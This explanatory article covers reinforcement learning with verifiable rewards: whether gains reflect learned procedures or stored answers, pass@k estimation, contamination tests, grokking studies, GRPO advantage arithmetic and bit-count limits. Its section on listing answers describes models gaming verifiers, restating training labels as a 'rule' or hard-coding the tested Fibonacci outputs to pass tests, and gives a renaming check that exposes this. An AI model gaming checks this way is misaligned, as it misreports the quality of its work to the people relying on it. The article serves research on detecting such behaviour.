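# When reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches answers instead of procedures

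## What counts as a lookup table and what counts as an algorithm

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely. Developers use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because their answers are easy to check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, gave the method its name. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made it a normal part of building a model.

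A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may have learned a procedure that works on new problems. It may instead have learned the answers to particular problems, or become better at retrieving answers it had stored long before this training. The score alone is often not enough to determine which of these happened.

### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes the problem "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" During training, the model writes several complete attempts, known as rollouts, each with some working and a final answer in a fixed format. A program called the verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with reward 1 more probable. GRPO, a common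 algorithm for this step, scores each rollout against the average reward of the rollouts on the same problem. Training then moves on to the next problem and eventually repeats the same problems.

For programming problems, the verifier usually runs tests. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10.

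The verifier in the prime-number case checks only the final answer, in Lambert's words "regardless of how the model arrived at it". Careful addition, a lucky guess and a remembered 77 all get the same reward of 1. Repetition also matters. Lambert notes that ordinary instruction tuning makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems. The reuse factor is the number of times the model trains on each problem.

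Let *x* be a problem, *y* a rollout and *R(x, y)* the reward. RLVR tries to maximise the average of *R* over the training problems and the rollouts the model produces for them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a separate quantity, *c(x, y)*, which is 1 when the response is actually correct. The two nearly always agree for prime numbers, but *R* indicates only whether the verifier accepted the response, and the training objective does not include *c*.

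### pass@1 and pass@k

Evaluators usually report results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right, averaged over a set of test problems. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Pass@*k* rises quickly with *k*. When *p* is one in eight, pass@8 is already about 66%, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 is below 1 by only about one part in 10^15.

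Nobody observes *p* directly, so evaluators have to estimate it from samples. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It takes *n* attempts, at least as many as *k*, counts the *m* that are right, and computes

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no right answer. Suppose one attempt in four is right and *k* is 2. Half of the six possible pairs include the right attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of one in four into the simpler formula would give 44%, and that shortcut is biased.

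A high pass@k shows how useful the model could be to someone who can recognise the right answer among *k* candidates. A user who can't check the answers gets something closer to pass@1. Guessing also inflates pass@k. For example, flipping a coin on true-or-false questions gives a pass@10 of 99.9%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at larger *k*. If one solves each problem half the time, its pass@10 is 99.9%. If the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@10 stays at 50%. A model that has stored some answers and can't solve the remaining problems would look like the second model, but so would a model with a sound method for only half the topics.

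### A list of sums and a way of adding

There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, counting 478 + 356 and 356 + 478 separately. They form a family because one procedure solves them all. A model could answer some of them by storing each sum with its answer, such as "478 + 356 = 834", as a single item. Or it could add the digits from right to left, carrying when needed. For 478 + 356, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. Then it adds 7, 5 and the carried 1 to get 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, it adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 834.

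A lookup table is behaviour that maps particular problems to particular answers, like a memorised list of sums, and fails when the problem changes. An algorithm is a procedure, like carrying in addition, that gives right answers across a whole family of problems, including problems that were not in the training data.

Suppose the training set contains 2,000 of the million sums. A model with a complete list of those 2,000 answers scores 100% on the training problems, and so does a model that carries. RLVR maximises the average reward over those same problems, so the reward does not favour either one. More training on the same sums will not show which model the developer has. Testing on a random sample from the full million will, because the list covers only 0.2% of the sums and carrying works on all of them.

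In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque used a larger version of this example to discuss whether correct behaviour is evidence of understanding. He imagined a person who cannot add, shut in a room with a book of instructions and asked to sum lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One possible book, Book A, gives the total for every possible list. It would need 10^200 entries, so it cannot physically exist, and storing only 10^20 of them would not help, because a randomly chosen list would almost never be among them. Another, Book B, explains how to add digit by digit and is about the size of a pamphlet.

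The addition procedure in Levesque's Book B includes a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits. A procedure can therefore use stored facts and still be an algorithm, so the definition has to depend on which problems it solves correctly. The label "algorithm" also means little until someone specifies the family of problems. A complete table for single digits has only 100 entries, and no test confined to single digits could distinguish it from a method. A full table of three-digit sums would pass every three-digit test but fail on four digits.

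*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a memorisation score as the share of problems that a model answers correctly in their original form but not consistently after a small change that leaves the method and difficulty about the same. If a model answers 90 out of 100 problems correctly and still answers only 30 of those correctly after the change, its score is 0.6. A low score suggests reasoning only when accuracy on the original problems is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

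Many real models fall somewhere between the list and the carrying procedure. Xie and colleagues describe models that memorise puzzles and improve at reasoning about them at the same time. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic that runs on a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose effects add up. As a simple example, a model that added each column correctly but never carried would get a three-digit sum right only when neither the units nor the tens produced a carry, which happens about 30% of the time. If it also had a list of the 2,000 training answers, it would score 100% on the training problems and about 30% on new ones. Neither label fits such a model, and for most models it makes more sense to ask how much of the problem family they get right and where they start to fail.

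### Three routes to a lookup table

RLVR can end in lookup behaviour in three different ways, and a test that exposes one of them may miss another entirely.

RLVR can teach a model to store answers. Suppose a model that cannot carry happens to produce 834 for 478 + 356 in one rollout out of eight. The verifier accepts it, and the update makes that rollout more likely. After the same problem has repeated, perhaps hundreds of times, the model gives 834 every time, but its answer to 479 + 356 may be no better than before. A developer with the training records can check for this by measuring accuracy before and after RLVR, both on the training problems and on new problems from the same family. If the model has stored answers, its accuracy will rise a lot on the training problems and little or not at all on the new ones.

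Outsiders have a harder time because many releases include neither the pre-RLVR model nor the problems used in RLVR, as *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) points out. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, therefore ask a narrower question, which is whether a given problem was in a finished model's RLVR training set. The usual detectors look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. That makes sense for pretraining, which teaches a model to reproduce text, but RLVR rewards a result and leaves the model to write its own working, so this signal is faint or missing.

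Tao and colleagues instead ask the model for a solution, show it that solution, and ask for a different one. On problems from the training set, the model tends to repeat its original approach. *Structural Convergence* relies on a related finding that repeated solutions to a trained problem come to resemble one another. Both are evidence that the model has trained on a problem, which is weaker than evidence that it has stored the answer. A model that had learned to carry digits correctly might also settle into one way of writing out the sums it had practised, so we would still need to change the numbers to tell whether it had stored the answers.

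**Retrieving answers from pretraining.** The model may already have the answers before RLVR begins. Public test problems are on the web with their solutions, and pretraining data includes a great deal of the web. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in training data at any stage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that RLVR can then make the model more likely to retrieve an answer it has already memorized. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, call the resulting shortcut "a direct mapping from specific prompts to memorized answers". This can happen even when the benchmark problems are not in the RLVR training set.

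Withholding part of a question can reveal whether a model has memorized it. One problem that Wu and colleagues use begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to work out the rest. If a model supplies the exact missing words, about 2^24 being a perfect nth power, and then gives the correct answer, 7, the problem was very probably in its training data. Running the same test on the model from before RLVR shows whether pretraining was the source. Researchers also need to test the model on newly generated problems of similar difficulty, because a model can remember a question and still be able to solve it.

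**Listing answers in the output.** In this case the lookup table is in the model's output, not in its weights as in the other two cases. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, study tasks in which a model receives descriptions of trains, each labeled with its direction, and must state a rule that explains the labels. Say that train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the model can also write, in the task's logical notation, that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound, which only restates the labels. A verifier accepts this answer if it checks only whether the response gives the right label for each listed train.

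In the notation above, this response has *R* = 1 and *c* = 0, whereas a stored or retrieved 834 is at least the correct answer. A model that can see or learn what Lambert's Fibonacci tests check could exploit them in the same way. It could pass them all with a function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for every other input.

Reading the model's output often reveals listing, but a list can take the form of a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". Testing on new problems does not reveal it, because the model can copy out a new set of labels just as easily. A better check is to keep the model's response fixed, rename the trains and cars in the task, and run the verifier again. The red-car rule still works, but a response that depends on the name train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

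### Why a reader of benchmark scores should care

People use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do on the much larger number of problems they have. If RLVR raises a model's score from 50% to 80% on a 500-problem test, the model answers 150 more problems correctly. Users can expect a similar improvement on other problems of the same kind if the gain comes from an algorithm, but a lookup table may have added only 150 answers that were already known.

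Contamination is only one way such a gain can mislead. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add two more: giving the trained model more attempts than the model it is compared with, and counting a greater willingness to answer as greater ability. They think RLVR works, but that claimed gains in reasoning should be treated as provisional until evaluators have controlled for these problems.

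Keeping a test set out of the RLVR training data, the usual safeguard, works reasonably well against answers stored during RLVR. It does little about retrieval if the same test set was on the web during pretraining. Writing new problems after the model's release fixes that, but does nothing about listing if the same verifier grades the new problems.

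## When small networks replace memorised answers with a rule

A neural network can memorise its training problems, fail on new ones for a long time, and then learn a rule that solves both. Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking. It is the clearest known case of a network replacing memorised answers with a rule, partly because the networks are small enough for researchers to work out the rule. The experiments use supervised training, where every problem comes with its correct answer and each update makes that answer more probable. RLVR supplies only a reward, so the findings may not apply to it.

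### Filling in half a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so 8 + 7 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 12 comes after 11, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations in the training set.

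Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with a random half of the table (about 4,650 equations) for training. The network got almost all of those right within 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000, so stopping at step 10,000 would have left a network that had only memorised answers. Accuracy on that half came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

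How long a network takes to generalise depends heavily on how much of the table it trains on. For a table of the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on around 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point made the median time to generalise 40–50% longer. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

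### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule that such a network learns for addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after roughly 10,000 passes over this training set.

The rule turns each number into an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as modular arithmetic requires. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers to add, *c* a candidate answer, and *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The computation goes as follows:

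1. The first layer converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. The output layer gives each candidate *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).
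4. The output layer also adds up these scores for several values of *k*. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

The twelve-hour clock is a smaller example. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The two identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the total, so its angle is 90°, the position of 3 on this clock. Candidate 3 therefore scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

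Candidate 3's score of 1 is only slightly higher than candidate 4's 0.87, and with 113 positions instead of 12, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several values of *k*. On the clock, *k* = 5 gives candidate 3 another 1 and candidate 4 a score of −0.87, which brings their totals to 2 and 0. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

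They checked this by editing the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while deleting all the others improved them, cutting the loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct answers) by 70%. This is stronger evidence of an algorithm than test accuracy alone, because it ties the right answers to a specific computation.

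Ootani (2026) notes in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that some trained networks reach the same answers by a different method, nicknamed "pizza" to contrast with the "clock" above. Ootani's own network, with only 11,856 weights, generalised without arranging its digits on a clean circle.

### The rule forms before test accuracy moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network had depended on them at each point in training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output and measures how well the rule works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training problems. If the network is answering from memory, removing them should raise the loss only a little.

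For the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised answers, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, so an ordinary training chart would have shown no progress. But excluded loss was rising and restricted loss had begun to fall, which means the network was gradually switching from memory to the rule on problems it already got right. Test loss did not drop until between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when it fell suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers.

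*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which studies a simpler type of network, reports that much of the structure of the addition rule is present even in networks trained on so many wrong answers that they never generalise. It concludes that grokking sharpens a rule that was already there. A poor test score is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no trace of the rule.

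These measures require a full description of the finished rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This is feasible for addition modulo 113, but even there Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and they say larger models would need automated methods.

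### Why weight decay favours the rule

It is not obvious why a network that already answers every training problem correctly should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give the most developed answer. It depends on weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They write the quantity that training minimises as

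total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, even after it has them all right. More confidence normally takes larger weights, and the last term penalises those.

Suppose the network contains two circuits, or parts of its computation, that each solve the training problems, one by recalling memorised answers and the other by applying the rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the rule circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The delay arises because the network learns the memorised answers faster.

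Whether the rule is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A stored list of sums needs another entry for every new sum, while a method of adding stays the same size. The list is therefore more efficient for a handful of examples, but the rule is more efficient for thousands. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the rule did not.

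The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. All the examples in the continued training were correct, and the networks had seen them before. As the researchers had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not change the critical size.

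Near the critical size, a network can end up generalising only partially. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs (12–16% of the table), and one of the six ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

### What later experiments corrected

Weight decay helps networks grok but is not essential. In a million-step run by Power and colleagues, a network grokked division without it, and Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. Yet the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation.

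Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace much of this discrepancy to rounding errors. A network that gets every training answer right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing its answers. Eventually the scores are so far apart that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and learning stops. This happens because, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives 1. Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that converts scores to probabilities with one less prone to this error. Their networks then grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, which is evidence against any account in which grokking requires shrinking weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had linked grokking to how training and test loss vary with the size of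 the weights.

Where weight decay is present, it does seem to set the pace. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay between memorising and generalising:

delay ∝ (1 / (learning rate × weight decay)) × log(*V*₁ / *V*₂).

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the squared sizes of the weights after memorising and after generalising. Across 293 runs, raising either the learning rate or the weight decay shortened the delay, as predicted. In Ootani's experiments, increasing weight decay raised the share of successful runs from 20% to 90%, but increasing it further reduced the share to zero.

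Networks can learn a rule without this delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn modular division and how long they took to fit an equal amount of random data. Small networks learned division faster than they could memorise, so they generalised with no delay. Larger networks memorise faster, and above a certain size they consistently memorised before they generalised. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay by feeding in numbers as short binary codes, which made the pairs harder to memorise.

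Ootani confirms that the number of examples matters and that the threshold can be sharp. On a task with 10,000 possible inputs, (*ab* + *cd*) modulo 10, four of ten runs generalised with 2,000 training examples, and all ten did with 3,000. With modulus 8, 2,000 examples were enough for all ten. But individual runs are unreliable, so a single run is weak evidence for a claim about grokking. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs, though it did not detectably change the overall success rate.

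More training does not guarantee that a network learns a rule either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a network of 10.6 million weights trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It scored about 98% on the kinds of sums it had seen but got all 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7 wrong. Very long training can even destroy a rule the network has learned. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without weight decay lost their ability to generalise after about ten million steps, although their training set had not changed.

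### How far RLVR runs meet these conditions

The small networks needed enough distinct examples, long training and usually some regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay). Typical RLVR runs seem to fall short on all three.

Similar numbers of training examples can cover very different shares of a task. The 3,800 pairs that Nanda and colleagues used were 30% of everything there was to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) includes ordinary comparison runs on 1,209 and 7,500 mathematics problems, but these are a tiny sample of school and competition mathematics, which has no finite table. There may be a critical size for such a collection, but the theory gives no way to calculate it. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies,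 without a clear division into memorised answers and a rule.

The two comparison runs reached their best mathematics scores after 1,160 steps. Grokking took thousands of steps in the quickest cases above and nearly a million in the division run.

The gap is largest for weight decay. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check proofs, uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a weight decay of 0.1. Their product is 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one 20,000th of the value in Nanda and colleagues' experiment. Over 1,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.005% at this rate, compared with 63% in the addition network. With the weight ratios that Truong and colleagues measured, their formula gives a delay of tens of millions of steps. This is a crude extrapolation from tiny networks, but the conclusion does not depend on its precision. The learning rate is not unusual for this kind of training,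 since *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses 4 × 10⁻⁷.

*ProofVerifier* also regularises the model by penalising it for moving away from its starting behaviour. However, this penalty favours whatever the model did before RLVR, which could be a sound method or a remembered answer.

RLVR also lacks the steady pressure that supervised training keeps applying after the network gets every answer right. Under GRPO, when all the rollouts on a problem are right, none beats the average, so the reward produces no update. Nothing then pushes the model to replace a stored answer with a rule that gives the same answer.

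RLVR need not end in a lookup table. Most of the networks in the grokking experiments started from random weights and had to build their rule, while a pretrained language model may already have a usable method that RLVR only needs to make more likely. But the comparison undermines the hope that a model that has stored its training answers will find the rule if training simply continues. Ungrokking also suggests that narrow training can erode a rule, though with so little weight decay the same mechanism would act very slowly.

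Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) finds something similar in pretraining, but different groups of data go through it at different times, with no single jump.

RLVR runs sometimes improve late or suddenly, which can look like grokking. In the one-example study, test scores kept rising after the model had mastered its only training problem, but weight decay made little difference to the gain. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) can predict sudden take-offs from the number of rollout groups likely to contain a success, without reference to a memorised table of answers.

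## How a right-or-wrong reward stores an answer

RLVR never shows the model the right answer, so training can store 834 as the answer to 478 + 356 only after the model has written 834 in at least one rollout. A lucky guess is enough. How quickly a lucky guess becomes a stored answer depends mostly on how many answers are possible and how often the same problem repeats during training.

### The score each rollout gets

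GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts on one problem and gives each an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of its update. *MIRL* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, writes out the formula in full:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ, with μ = (1/*G*) Σ *r*ⱼ and σ = √((1/*G*) Σ (*r*ⱼ − μ)²).

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

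Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 478 + 356 and only one gives 834. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.3307. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307, or about +2.65, and each incorrect attempt gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307, or about −0.38.

If four of the eight were right, the advantages would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If seven were right, each success would get only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the rarer outcome in a group the larger advantage in magnitude. Lucky correct answers are very rare on problems the model can't solve, so GRPO reinforces them strongly when they occur.

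When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, discard such groups. All-wrong groups are a serious obstacle on hard problems because the model learns nothing from them.

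### Guessing and reasoning get the same credit

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to each of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the example, the useful steps, any irrelevant remarks and the final 834 all get +2.65. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the method does not evaluate individual steps. A lucky guess therefore gets the same weight as careful working, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that training can teach the model to guess.

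The worry is weaker over many groups than in a single one, because an irrelevant remark also appears in failed rollouts, where it gets negative credit that tends to cancel the positive credit. Pang and Wang prove that, for large groups, a token's average credit is proportional to how much it changes the chance of success. If writing down a carried 1 raises that chance from 30% to 60%, it gets credit in proportion to the 30-point rise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that GRPO favours logically sound working over working that reaches the right answer by coincidence, though that can hold only where sound working succeeds more often than unsound working.

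Neither argument rules out a stored answer. Once the model reliably remembers 834, recalling it succeeds every time, while carrying still sometimes fails. Recall then earns more credit on average for that sum.

### How many visits a lucky guess takes

Take a model that cannot add and picks its answer at random from the 900 three-digit numbers. Each visit to the problem gives it 16 rollouts. The chance of at least one hit in *v* visits is

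1 − (899/900)^(16*v*).

The first hit takes 900 rollouts on average, or about 56 visits. The same formula gives other answer formats:

| Possible answers | 1 visit | 10 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 (multiple choice) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 900 (three digits) | 1.8% | 16% | 83% |
| 90,000 (five digits) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

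With 2,000 three-digit sums in the training set, the model would have guessed about 330 correctly by chance at least once after ten visits to each sum, and about 1,660 after a hundred visits.

Each hit multiplies the chance of writing 834 by a factor that depends on the model and the learning rate, and storing the answer takes more than one hit. If each hit tripled the chance, later hits would come faster and faster, and the model would be nearly certain to write 834 after about 1,350 rollouts, or 84 visits to the problem. If each hit multiplied the chance by only 1.1, it would take around 9,900 rollouts, or more than 600 visits.

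*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* gives a rough check, using small networks that had to learn one value out of *N* from a right-or-wrong reward. They needed 19, 129 and 599 attempts when *N* was 10, 100 and 500. For the two larger *N*, that is only 20–30% more than the *N* attempts it takes on average to reach a first correct guess. Networks that saw the value directly needed two. But a version with a language model converged in only 3 of 120 runs, so the experiment does not show how much one correct guess strengthens an answer in real RLVR.

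The average number of lucky hits on a problem is easy to estimate before training:

visits × rollouts per visit ÷ number of possible answers.

To make stored guesses rare, a developer needs this number to be well below 1. With 900 answers and 16 rollouts per visit, the chance of any hit stays below 10% through five visits. Doubling the rollouts per visit raises that chance as much as doubling the visits. A yes-or-no question gets eight hits on average in the first visit alone, so asking for the sum itself is much safer than asking whether it is more than 800.

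Adding options to a multiple-choice question only partly prevents flawed reasoning from reaching the right answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats success after flawed reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic bias towards the right option. Extra options make a random guess less likely to succeed, but they do little to reduce the bias unless the wrong options are tempting.

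This assumes that guesses are independent and equally likely, that the verifier accepts one answer, and that the model does not change between visits. In practice, a model makes some guesses more often than others. A model that adds each column but never carries will write 724 every time and may never reach 834, while one that gives 834 in 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of reaching it on the first visit. Training on other problems between visits also changes how often the model makes each guess.

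More importantly, a model that can sometimes do the sum can reach the right answer by working it out, without a lucky guess, and repetition could still teach it to store that answer. The formula is therefore useful for rejecting a bad answer format, but only experiments on repetition can show how many repeats are safe.

### How much a single reward can teach

Information theory explains why storing answers this way is slow. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, its right-or-wrong reward carries on average

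*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is one half. At a success rate of 1/8 it is 0.54 bits, and at 1/900 it is 0.0125 bits, so a visit with 16 rollouts supplies at most 0.2 bits. Supervised training on the answer 834 supplies log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, per example. For a yes-or-no question, the reward and the copied answer both carry one bit, so RLVR can store the answer as easily as supervised training can.

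John Schulman published this argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025). LoRA is a training method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Schulman's proof starts from the update, which is the advantage multiplied by a list of numbers giving the direction that makes the rollout more likely. That direction depends only on the model and the rollout. Information about which answers the verifier accepts must come through the advantage, so each rollout can supply only about one bit of it, however large the model is.

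Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. Each rollout's reward provides at most one bit, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. The smallest LoRA setting trained about 3 million weights on a Llama model with 8 billion, and the model learned as well as it did when all 8 billion were trained. Schulman adds that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO.

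The 320,000-bit ceiling does not rule out a lookup table, since ten thousand unrelated three-digit answers amount to only about 98,000 bits. A full table for the 2,000 sums above needs about 19,600 bits. While the model is still guessing, ten visits per sum supply at most 4,000 bits, but a hundred visits can supply up to 40,000, which is enough for the whole table.

People often use the same bit counts to argue that reinforcement learning teaches very little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that models learn about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning on long reasoning. The paper also notes that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth far more than others.

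*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, bases its challenge on that last point. Reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps. It also beats supervised training on the model's own successful rollouts, even though that training supplies far more bits by this count. The essay proposes that most of the information in text concerns wording that doesn't affect the task, while the reward concerns only success. It still accepts that reinforcement learning supplies too few bits to teach something like a language from scratch.

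Picking one of eight methods the model can already use takes 3 bits. Storing 2,000 separate answers takes thousands of times as many. Limited information should therefore favour a method over stored answers, but only when the model can already use a suitable method.

### Why many problems favour a shared method

The number of different problems should matter too. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that in supervised training, similar examples push the weights in similar directions, so their pushes reinforce each other. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that directions from only one or a few examples are weak, and that a network that has to fit each example separately is memorising. Applying this to RLVR is an argument by analogy, not an experimental finding.

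Suppose each sum's update has two parts of equal size. One improves carrying and is the same for every sum. The other ties that particular sum to its answer and points in a different direction each time. Averaging over 100 sums leaves the carrying part at full size and shrinks each sum's own part to a hundredth. With 8 sums it shrinks only to an eighth, and with one sum there is no difference at all. (Common optimisers rescale the update for each weight separately, so the real ratios would be less tidy.)

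The small parts still accumulate if the same sums keep coming back. They can stop accumulating when every answer in a group is right, because the advantage is then zero. If the model learns to carry reliably before it has stored the answers, the rewards stop producing updates and the table stops growing. With few problems, the model is more likely to store the answers first, and the updates then stop before it has learned to carry. For example, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama models quickly memorised a training set of eight problems.

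However, an update direction that many problems share may not reflect a sound method. It could reflect the required answer format, or a habit of saying yes when most of the right answers are yes. The argument also holds only if successful rollouts use a common method, because the updates from lucky guesses at 2,000 different sums would have little in common to accumulate.

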